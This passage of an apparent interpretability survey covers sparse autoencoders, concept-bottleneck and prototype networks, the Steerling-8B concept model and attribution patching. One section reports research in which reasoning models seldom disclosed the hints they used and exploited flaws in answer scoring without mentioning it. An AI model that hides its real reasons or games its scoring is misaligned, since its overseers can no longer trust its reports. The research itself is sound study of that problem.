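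loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises large codes, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Penalising the number of nonzero codes would be more direct, but that number usually stays the same when a code changes slightly, so its gradient is usually zero and can't guide training. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers also fix the length of each entry at 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every code and double the length of every entry, which would reduce the penalty without making the codes any sparser.

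The penalty makes codes too small, an effect called shrinkage. If the correct code is 1, minimising (1 − z)² + λz gives z = 1 − λ/2. Several variants avoid this. TopK autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k largest codes for each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch, so that complicated inputs can use more entries. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each entry, and Gated autoencoders decide whether an entry is active separately from how large its code should be. Another problem is dead entries, which almost never activate and can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. One remedy is to restart them from inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

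Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to small language models and later to models as large as GPT-4. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 entries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 32 times the number of activations in the layer. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these dictionaries, lists autoencoders for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

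### Naming the parts

None of these procedures names the concepts it finds. The simplest way to name an entry is to look at the inputs with the highest codes for it. Ghorbani and colleagues checked whether people agreed about such examples. Thirty participants picked the odd image out of six correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less on what to call the concepts, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym of it. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

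Fel and colleagues ran a similar test of CRAFT in which all five images came from the same class. Machine learning experts answered correctly 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Factorising an earlier layer raised these figures to 75% and 67%, although the improvement for experts was not statistically significant.

Tens of thousands of entries are too many for people to inspect, so language models usually name them. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 of the text sequences that activated an entry most strongly and asked for a short description of the entry. A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 new sequences, half of which activated the entry, and predicted which ones did. The description's score was the accuracy of these predictions, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

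This test detects names that are plainly wrong, but it can miss exceptions. Suppose an entry responds to nearly every word that starts with S but never to "short". The name "words that start with S" would still score well, because "short" would rarely appear among 50 random sequences.

### Splitting and absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) documents this exception in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One entry seemed to detect words starting with S, but it stayed at zero for "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe could recover its first letter from the activations. A different entry, specific to "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's as the main entry's was, but its code was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.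 Ablating this entry had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but ablating only the part that did not lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty leads to what Chanin and colleagues call absorption, in which an autoencoder's entry for a specific word also takes on a more general property. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so using one entry for both properties incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case, and they found it in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

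The same thing can happen with network B. Its shortfall and correction units have activations (2, 1) when both inputs are 0, (1, 0) when exactly one input is 1, and (0, 0) when both are 1. A dictionary with one entry per unit, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructs the first case with codes of 2 and 1, which gives a penalty of 3λ. If (2, 1)/√5 replaces the second entry, that entry alone reconstructs the activations perfectly with a code of √5, which lowers the penalty to about 2.24λ. The entry for the shortfall unit, (1, 0), then has a code of 0 when the shortfall is greatest. A researcher might reasonably name the two entries "exactly one input" and "neither input" without discovering that a single unit measures the shortfall in both cases.

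Splitting is less of a problem. In another dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate entries for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Both are easy to recognise, and whether one entry or two is better depends on what the researcher wants to study. Absorption is worse for someone who wants to use an entry to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour, because the exceptions are hard to anticipate.

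### A different seed gives a different dictionary

Training starts from random weights. To test how much this affects the result, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the entries of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 entries for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% of their roughly 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B.

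The entries that didn't match were often interpretable. One, whose name scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the other dictionary had nothing similar. A single dictionary therefore probably misses many learned features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

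Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Unstable entries, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, were active less often than stable ones, and their automatically generated names were more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing unstable entries also affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they were active.

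The type of autoencoder matters too, as their results for dictionaries with about 60 active entries per token show.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Entries in at least 95% of runs | Entries in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of autoencoder reconstructs the activations least well. More training reduced the share of unstable dictionary entries at first, but that share levelled off at about 8%. However, Gerasimov and colleagues collected the most reproducible entries from several runs and used them as the starting point for training a new autoencoder. The resulting dictionary was more stable and reconstructed the activations almost as well. The drawback is having to train several autoencoders first.

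They suspect that many unstable entries are different descriptions of the same region. If several learned features lie in one plane, for example, one run may describe the plane with one set of directions and another run with a rotated set. They tested this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable entries from different runs do occupy similar regions, but the effective dimension of these regions is about 60% of the whole layer's, so the entries could still differ considerably.

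### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

The correct features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active far more often than others, as in real models. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were among the most frequent, which makes the method less useful for finding rare behaviours. TopK recovered 99.9% when every direction was equally frequent, so the failure is not inevitable, but the results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning the correct directions.

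They also compared autoencoders for real language models with three partly random baselines. One kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. The third let the directions change during training, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above.

The best baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on the standard tests: 0.87 versus 0.90 for the accuracy of names, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single entry, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts. A successful edit might make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French.

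Most of the close results came from the third baseline, which is less random than it sounds. An entry with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start. That is far above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, so training can move an entry a long way towards something useful. The stricter baselines did worse on some tests. With fixed random directions, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from about 0.73 to around 0.6. But detecting a concept with one entry worked as well with fixed directions as with trained ones in at least one setting (0.70 for both), so that test is poor evidence that a dictionary is correct. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders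 themselves.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the autoencoder. In many settings, autoencoders for Pythia models with random weights had naming and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. This can happen because an untrained model still gives different words different activations, so an entry can respond consistently to one word and be given an accurate name even though the model has learned nothing.

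Stability across seeds distinguishes trained models from untrained ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable dictionary entries fell sharply, but the entries' names could still score highly. Checking a dictionary against a second seed and an untrained model therefore reveals problems that a naming score alone would not.

### From parts to mechanism

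The loss function contains the layer's activations and their reconstruction, but not the network's output or the weights that connect the layer to the rest of the network. In the version of network A with an idle unit, that unit's activation is 1 when neither input is on, and its outgoing weight is zero. An autoencoder for that layer would need an entry for "neither input" to reconstruct the activations. The entry would be stable and easy to name, but the output would not depend on it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an entry in a sparse autoencoder can help to reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the computation.

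Barez and colleagues recommend three tests of whether an entry matters to the model's behaviour. Ablating it should remove the behaviour associated with its name, activating it should produce that behaviour, and it should not affect other concepts. The idle entry fails the first two tests.

Even an entry that passes may not correspond to a step in the computation. In the sparser dictionary for network B, ablating the "neither input" entry when both inputs are 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. The entry seems simply to hold the output at 0, but B actually subtracts 2 through its shortfall unit and adds 1 back through its correction unit. The entry combines the two units into one direction, so a researcher can see the subtraction and the correction only by following the weights into and out of each unit. Attribution graphs add connections between dictionary entries, but the entries still come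 from an autoencoder or transcoder that could have divided the activations differently.

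## How do networks built to explain themselves work, and what do they cost?

Any post-hoc explanation of a trained network may misdescribe it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people should avoid this risk in areas such as bail decisions and medicine by using models they can read directly. An explanation that matched the network on every input could replace the network. If it matches only 90% of the predictions, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know which ones those are.

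Rudin also disputed the idea that readable models must be less accurate. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in US courts.

Two equally accurate models can give the same input scores of opposite sign, and a post-hoc explanation describes the model that training happened to produce. Madsen and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the terms of the explanation before training, although the scores can still vary between runs.

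Rudin's argument is strongest for tables, where each column already means something. A pixel or a fragment of a word means little by itself, so a network for images or text must first compute the units its explanation will refer to. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups self-explaining networks by the form of their explanations: input scores, explicit functions, concepts, prototypes or logical rules.

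### Additive networks

An additive network gives each input feature its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

Each fᵢ may contain many hidden units, but it takes a single number as input, so one curve can show its output for every input. The explanation of a prediction is the list of values fᵢ(xᵢ). Moving a constant from one curve to another doesn't change the model's output, so researchers usually shift each curve to average zero over the data.

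An additive network can't represent interactions between features. For example, the best additive fit to AND is −¼ + ½x1 + ½x2, which is wrong by ¼ on all four inputs.

| x1 | x2 | AND | Additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −¼ | ¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |

More hidden units wouldn't help an additive network fit AND exactly. For any additive function, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is 0, while for AND it is 1. The sizes of the errors on the four inputs must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error must be ¼ or more.

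If an output above ½ counts as "yes", the additive fit still classifies all four inputs correctly. For XOR, the same expression equals −2, so at least one error is ½ or more. No additive network can classify all four XOR inputs correctly at any threshold.

How much accuracy these networks lose on real data also depends on the task. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.830, compared with 0.832 for an ordinary network. But for Californian house prices, the additive network's error was 0.562, compared with 0.492 for the ordinary network. Location probably explains part of this gap, because separate curves for longitude and latitude can't capture the interaction that Tsang and colleagues found between them. Adding a term for that pair would let the network represent an expensive neighbourhood, and the term could be shown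 as a map. This works only for a few pairs, because each one adds another map for people to read.

### Coefficients that depend on the input

A self-explaining neural network (SENN), which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, keeps the weighted sum of a linear model but computes new weights for every input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x).

One part of the network computes the concept values hᵢ(x), and another computes the coefficients θᵢ(x). The product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) is each concept's contribution. One concept's coefficient can depend on the other concepts, so the network can represent interactions between them.

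Without further constraints, though, the coefficients can be almost arbitrary. For example, a SENN that computes x1 × x2, which equals AND when each input is 0 or 1, could use the two inputs as its concepts and either (x2, 0) or (0, x1) as its coefficients. Both choices always produce the same output, but at (1, 1) the first gives all the credit to x1 and the second to x2.

SENN therefore penalises differences between the coefficients and the gradient of the output with respect to the concepts, so the coefficients should predict the effect of a small change. Some functions can't meet this condition exactly, even with a constant added to the sum. Network A would need a constant of −1 where it is active, because its gradient there is (1, 1) and its output is x1 + x2 − 1, but a constant of 0 where it is inactive, because its gradient and output there are both 0. The strength of the penalty sets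 the balance between accurate predictions and accurate coefficients.

Other designs restrict the coefficients differently. Attention makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. Some networks select a fixed number of inputs and hide the rest from the part that makes the prediction. The hidden inputs can still affect the prediction, because the selection itself can encode the answer. Suppose a selector for AND receives both inputs and passes on x1 when the answer is "yes" and x2 when it is "no". The predictor can then get every answer right by checking which input it received. At (1, 1) the explanation would mention only x1, although x2 matters just as much. Ji and colleagues warn more generally that a separate structure for contributions doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful.

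### Prototypes that look like something else

Prototype networks explain a prediction by comparing the input with training examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes ProtoPNet, which works in three steps.

1. Convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each patch.
2. The network compares every patch vector z with every prototype vector p and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
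3. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the logit for each class.

The similarity is

log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)],

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. Users can therefore see a picture of each prototype, and an explanation might match a bird's wing to a wing in a training photograph. On 200 species of birds, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary version of the same network.

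The first step is weak because the network measures similarity between vectors that ordinary opaque layers compute. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that changes to an image too small for people to notice could move a prototype's best match to an unrelated part of the image. Image compression could also change the similarity scores even when the pictures looked the same. A person who sees two similar wings may assume that their shape produced the match when the network responded to colour, texture or compression. A patch vector can also depend on pixels outside the patch that the explanation displays.

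One way to make a prototype network's comparisons easier to interpret is to alter the colour, texture or shape of an image patch and report which change most affects its similarity to the prototype. Another, used in PIP-Net (2023), is to train the network to assign the same prototypes to two altered copies of an image, which discourages it from relying on differences that people ignore. Neither method explains how the network's layers compute the vectors being compared.

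### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and uses only their scores to predict the answer. Suppose the last step for the zebra classifier is

zebra logit = −6 + 5 × striped + 4 × hooves.

Scores of 0.97 for "striped" and 0.90 for "hooves" give a logit of 2.45. If shadows reduce the "striped" score to 0.10, the logit falls to −1.90. A user who can see the stripes can set that score to 1, raising the logit to 2.60. A user may also notice the mistake with a probe or a heat map, but can't correct it this way.

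Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) on bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes and knee X-rays with ten. They trained some models jointly, adjusting the concept scores to improve the final prediction as well as to match the concept labels. In others, they trained the two steps independently, using the true concept labels to train the second step.

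| Task | Ordinary network | Joint bottleneck | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, error rate | 17.5% | 19.9% | 24.0% |
| Severity of knee arthritis, average error (RMSE) | 0.441 | 0.418 | 0.435 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy somewhat on birds but not on X-rays. Replacing two of the ten predicted X-ray concepts with the correct labels reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

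Joint training has a serious drawback called leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose "striped" is the only concept and the network has to distinguish zebras from tigers. It could output 0.97 for zebras and 0.99 for tigers, and the last step could use

zebra logit − tiger logit = 1,000 × (0.98 − striped).

The difference is 10 for zebras and −10 for tigers, so the network classifies both correctly. The explanation is "striped" for both animals, but the decision depends on the second decimal place. Leakage also breaks correction, because if a user sets "striped" to 1 for a zebra, the network classifies it as a tiger.

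Madsen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, and a model with leakage can have one without the other. If a concept variable named "sports" also encodes gender, its score may correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but its name misdescribes what the variable represents.

Independent training removes the incentive to hide information in the scores, but it has the drawback seen in the bird results. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the information hidden in the decimals, but the example network then can't distinguish the two animals without another concept, such as "orange". Since no list of concepts covers everything, some generative models add unnamed concepts that can carry what the list leaves out, and penalise their overlap with the named ones.

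### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, applies this idea. The company Guide Labs released the base model in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues, the team that built it, published a technical report in June. Almost all the evidence about the model comes from this team.

The researchers first had to find enough concepts. They had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. They clustered the tags, discarded incoherent clusters, merged near-duplicates and had a language model name the results. The final library has 33,732 concepts, mostly topics. A smaller network then used the library to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

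People checked a sample of these names. When shown only a concept's most characteristic words, they recognised a coherent idea in 55% of responses. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people 3.50. This is good evidence that the names fit the labelled text, but it doesn't establish whether the model's own variables have the same meaning.

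In an ordinary language model, the last transformer layer produces a vector h for each position, and multiplying it by the output weights W_y gives the logit for token y. Steerling-8B first divides h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is the direction the model has learned for it. The second sum covers 101,196 unnamed concepts, and ε is the residual, meaning whatever the concepts leave over. Because the output layer is linear, the logit divides in the same way:

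logit(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y.

The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, so an explanation of one logit has no more than 160 concept contributions.

Training has four goals: predict missing tokens, match the concept labels, make the unnamed concepts reconstruct what the named ones miss, and keep the two groups from encoding the same information. The labels apply to whole passages rather than to single tokens, so the model combines a concept's activations kₜ at the masked positions t of a passage:

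P(concept in passage) = 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ).

Activations of 0.5 at two positions and 0 elsewhere, for example, give a probability of 0.75.

To limit leakage, the researchers at first gave the output layer the true labels instead of the predicted activations, and they kept doing so at least half of the time until pretraining ended. When they let this share fall to zero in a trial with a smaller model, the average rating for how well the words each concept promoted matched its name, as judged by a language model, was about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. The full model reached 3.77 after a later stage in which it gradually switched to its own predictions.

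### What an exact split can show

The three parts of each logit add up to it exactly, but we can't learn much about the concepts from that alone. The parts would add up for any set of concepts, even random ones, because the researchers define the residual as the part of h that the concepts don't cover. Error nodes make the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues add up in the same way.

An exact split isn't unique either. Steerling-8B has 134,928 concept directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Suppose a smaller space has the directions (1, 0) for "striped", (0, 1) for "horse-like" and (1, 1) for "zebra". The vector h = (1, 1) could be one unit of "zebra", or one unit each of "striped" and "horse-like". If W_y is also (1, 1), the logit is 2 in both cases, but all of it comes from "zebra" in the first and half each from "striped" and "horse-like" in the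 second. Steerling-8B computes one set of activations for each input, but the quality of the explanation depends on the training that produced them.

The residual also lets information bypass the concepts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier version without a residual, in which information could reach the output only through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because removing it hurt performance. In a smaller model trained without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

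Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results don't conflict, because the small model had to learn everything without a residual, whereas Steerling-8B trained with one and had it removed only for the test.

### How much passes through named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a prediction that concepts account for as

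share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|),

where each term is a group's total contribution to the logit. The average was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% for a version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they are only an upper limit on the share that passes through named ones. Contributions of 3 from named concepts, 2 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the residual give a share of 83%. Contributions of 0.1, 4.9 and 1 give the same share, although the named concepts then explain almost nothing. Training also raises the share whether or not the names are useful, because the unnamed concepts are trained to reproduce whatever the named ones miss. Someone has to study the text that activates an unnamed concept to find out what it means, as with an entry in a sparse autoencoder.

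Fine-tuning made the named and unnamed concepts harder to separate. Their measured overlap, which should be low, rose from 1.55 in the base model to 2.86 in the fine-tuned one. An explanation from the fine-tuned model may therefore split one idea between a named concept and an unnamed one.

### Masks the model has seen before

Steerling-8B largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar masked inputs because it is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. During fine-tuning, the researchers masked the user's messages as well as the model's answers so that masked words would be normal inputs in prompts too.

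Steerling-8B's input scores come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Training uses either the mask or the word, while the points on the path between them mix the two embeddings. Madsen and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that the whole path consists of familiar states. Masking a word and measuring the change in the logit would avoid those mixtures.

The model can also list training passages, which it finds by searching for text similar to its output. Madsen and colleagues state that this similarity doesn't show that the passages caused the output.

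### Editing the concepts

If the model uses a concept's direction, adding that direction to its activations should make it write about the concept. After pretraining, this worked only partly in a test of 72 concepts, in which a language model graded the results from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
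| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Adding a concept's direction put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the writing got worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. Knowing exactly how much a concept contributed to the logit didn't guarantee that the earlier layers would respond sensibly to an edit.

To fix this, the researchers trained the model for editing as well. In four short phases, they added concept directions during training and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing words associated with it. After this stage, which also included more ordinary training, the scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Quality was still well below what prompting had achieved before this stage.

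Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" to remove that concept also made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the direction had been lowering their logits. The researchers now subtract it only from the logits of words that the concept promotes. This prevents the side effect, but the original result shows that a concept can have effects its name doesn't suggest.

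### The cost of Steerling's concepts

To measure the overhead of the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained families of smaller models with and without it, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token prediction. Their results support much of the earlier claim by Ismail and colleagues that this overhead is a "fixed tax". The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. Models with the layer kept improving with more compute, as did all four measures of interpretability. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and separating named from unnamed ones, while more training text mainly improved the match between concepts and their names.

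An equation fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72. But Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of those models, so the comparison between models with and without concepts doesn't extend to its scale. The concept library was also so large relative to the smallest models that it probably distorted the trend.

Comparisons with other companies' models give a rougher estimate of how much performance is lost at full size. Those companies' base models, listed below, used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The averages cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the fine-tuned ones.

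| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base model of Steerling-8B as within about 10% of its peers' average score of 57.8. But it beats only the two oldest models and trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. After fine-tuning, it trails three of its five peers by 18 to 22 points.

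The concepts may not cause most of this gap. The researchers also used less compute and included too little mathematics and code in the pretraining data. They masked too many tokens late in pretraining, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before later training restored it. "Competitive for its compute" is a fair description of the base model, but these results can't show that the concepts barely reduce performance at this size.

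### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a self-explanation. The text can influence the answer, because the model reads it while generating what follows, but nothing in the architecture makes it an accurate report of the computation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their answers, but in five of six settings they mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. Madsen and colleagues likewise argued in 2026 that training doesn't tie the written reasoning to the hidden states that produce the answer. Written reasoning can still be useful evidence, especially when it reveals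 a problem, but a reason missing from the text may still have affected the answer.

### Readable at the end, opaque before it

A concept layer ties its explanation to the answer, but only in the last step. Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee covers specific questions about attribution and is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after 32 transformer layers. It can show that the concept "legal text" raised the logit for "court", but not how those layers detected that the text was legal. ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models have the same limit, because only their final sums are readable, not the layers that compute the similarities or concept scores. Researchers can also try to simplify the earlier layers, for example by training networks with sparse weights.

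A readable last step doesn't show how the earlier layers compute the concept scores. Suppose a bottleneck has one concept, "both inputs present", and outputs its score. The layers before it could compute that score as network A does or as network B does. In both cases, the explanation at (1, 1) is that the concept has a score of 1 and contributes 1 to the output. A user could also correct the score in the same way in both. To tell the two apart, one would have to ablate the units before the bottleneck.

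## Where do these methods overlap with circuit analysis?

Researchers can use Shapley values to score a network's hidden units as well as inputs such as pixels or words. Hidden-unit scores distinguish networks A and B at (1, 0), where each input has a Shapley value of 0 in both networks relative to the baseline (0, 0). When hidden units are removed by setting them to zero, A's unit also scores 0, but B's shortfall unit scores −1 because B would output 1 without it.

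Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it examines a network's internals and tests causal claims by intervening on those internals. These criteria apply to how a researcher uses a method, so most methods in the other classes can meet them in some studies and not in others.

### Estimating a patch with a gradient

Activation patching measures one component's effect at a time. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of runs therefore grows with the number of inputs times the number of components. For 1,000 prompts and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is 144,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects for all components together, and *RelP* (2025) puts its cost at two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is

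estimated effect = (a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂M/∂a,

where a is a component's activation, M is the output measure, and the gradient comes from the clean run. Apart from its sign, this is the familiar product of a gradient and a distance from a baseline, with the corrupted activation as the baseline. Edge attribution patching scores connections in the same way. It multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input.

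The estimate is exact for the hidden units of A and B because these units feed the output directly. Suppose the clean input is (1, 1) and the corrupted input is (1, 0). The activation of A's unit falls by 1 and its gradient is 1, while the activation of B's shortfall unit rises by 1 and its gradient is −1. Both products are −1, so the scores are equal, but the gradients show that A's unit raises the output and B's lowers it.

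The estimate can be wrong when a threshold lies between the clean and corrupted values. Here are the results for the connection from x2 to A's hidden unit when x1 is 0.5.

| Clean x2 | Corrupted x2 | Actual change in output | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated effects with those measured by exact patches and found a fairly weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit suggested that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Researchers can correct an overestimate by running the exact patch, but they may never test a connection whose effect is wrongly estimated as zero.

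Integrated Gradients partly fixes this problem. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant, EAP-IG, that replaces the single gradient with the average gradient over points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the example above, the average gradient is ½ in both directions, which gives the correct answers. *RelP* instead adapts layer-wise relevance propagation for the same purpose. Circuit researchers have thus adopted several attribution methods, and the weaknesses of those methods carry over to circuit analysis.

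An estimated patch predicts the result of an intervention without performing it. It is a good way to choose candidates for a circuit, but the causal evidence comes from the exact patches or ablations that follow.

### Interactions between attention heads

Redundancy is a problem for any method that tests components one at a time. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over when the name movers are switched off, so the output changes little. Either group of heads is enough on its own, like either input to an OR gate, so their interaction is negative. A search for interactions could reveal this redundancy.

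Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to look for interactions between attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They treated each head as a feature, set the outputs of random groups of heads to zero, and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. They did this separately for three early, three middle and three late layers. They then used the interactions to decide which heads to remove.

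At all three pruning levels tested, models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate on new questions than models pruned with a linear method that ignores interactions. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices of heads. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers.

This experiment meets both of Barez and colleagues' criteria, since it intervenes on internal components, but it doesn't explain what any head does. Two heads might interact because one duplicates the other's function or because one depends on the other's output. The sign of the interaction helps to separate these cases, but path patching is needed to find out what information passes between the heads. Replacing the heads' outputs with something other than zero could also give different interactions.

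### SHAP on learned features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied attribution to the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. They ran GPT-2 small on sentences from film reviews and used the autoencoder to express the activations of layer 7 in terms of 32,768 features. They then trained two probes on these features, one linear and one with 32 hidden units, to predict whether a review was positive. They used SHAP and other methods to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output.

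The experiment measured causal effects by increasing the activation of each of 116 learned features inside GPT-2 and recording how the logit for "wonderful" changed relative to the logit for "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these effects.

| Score | Probe | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
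| Probe's weights | Linear | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 32 hidden units | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32 hidden units | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Importance scores were only weakly related to the size of the effects, and SHAP scores did not track their direction. For the probe with hidden units, scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found what matters in the language model.

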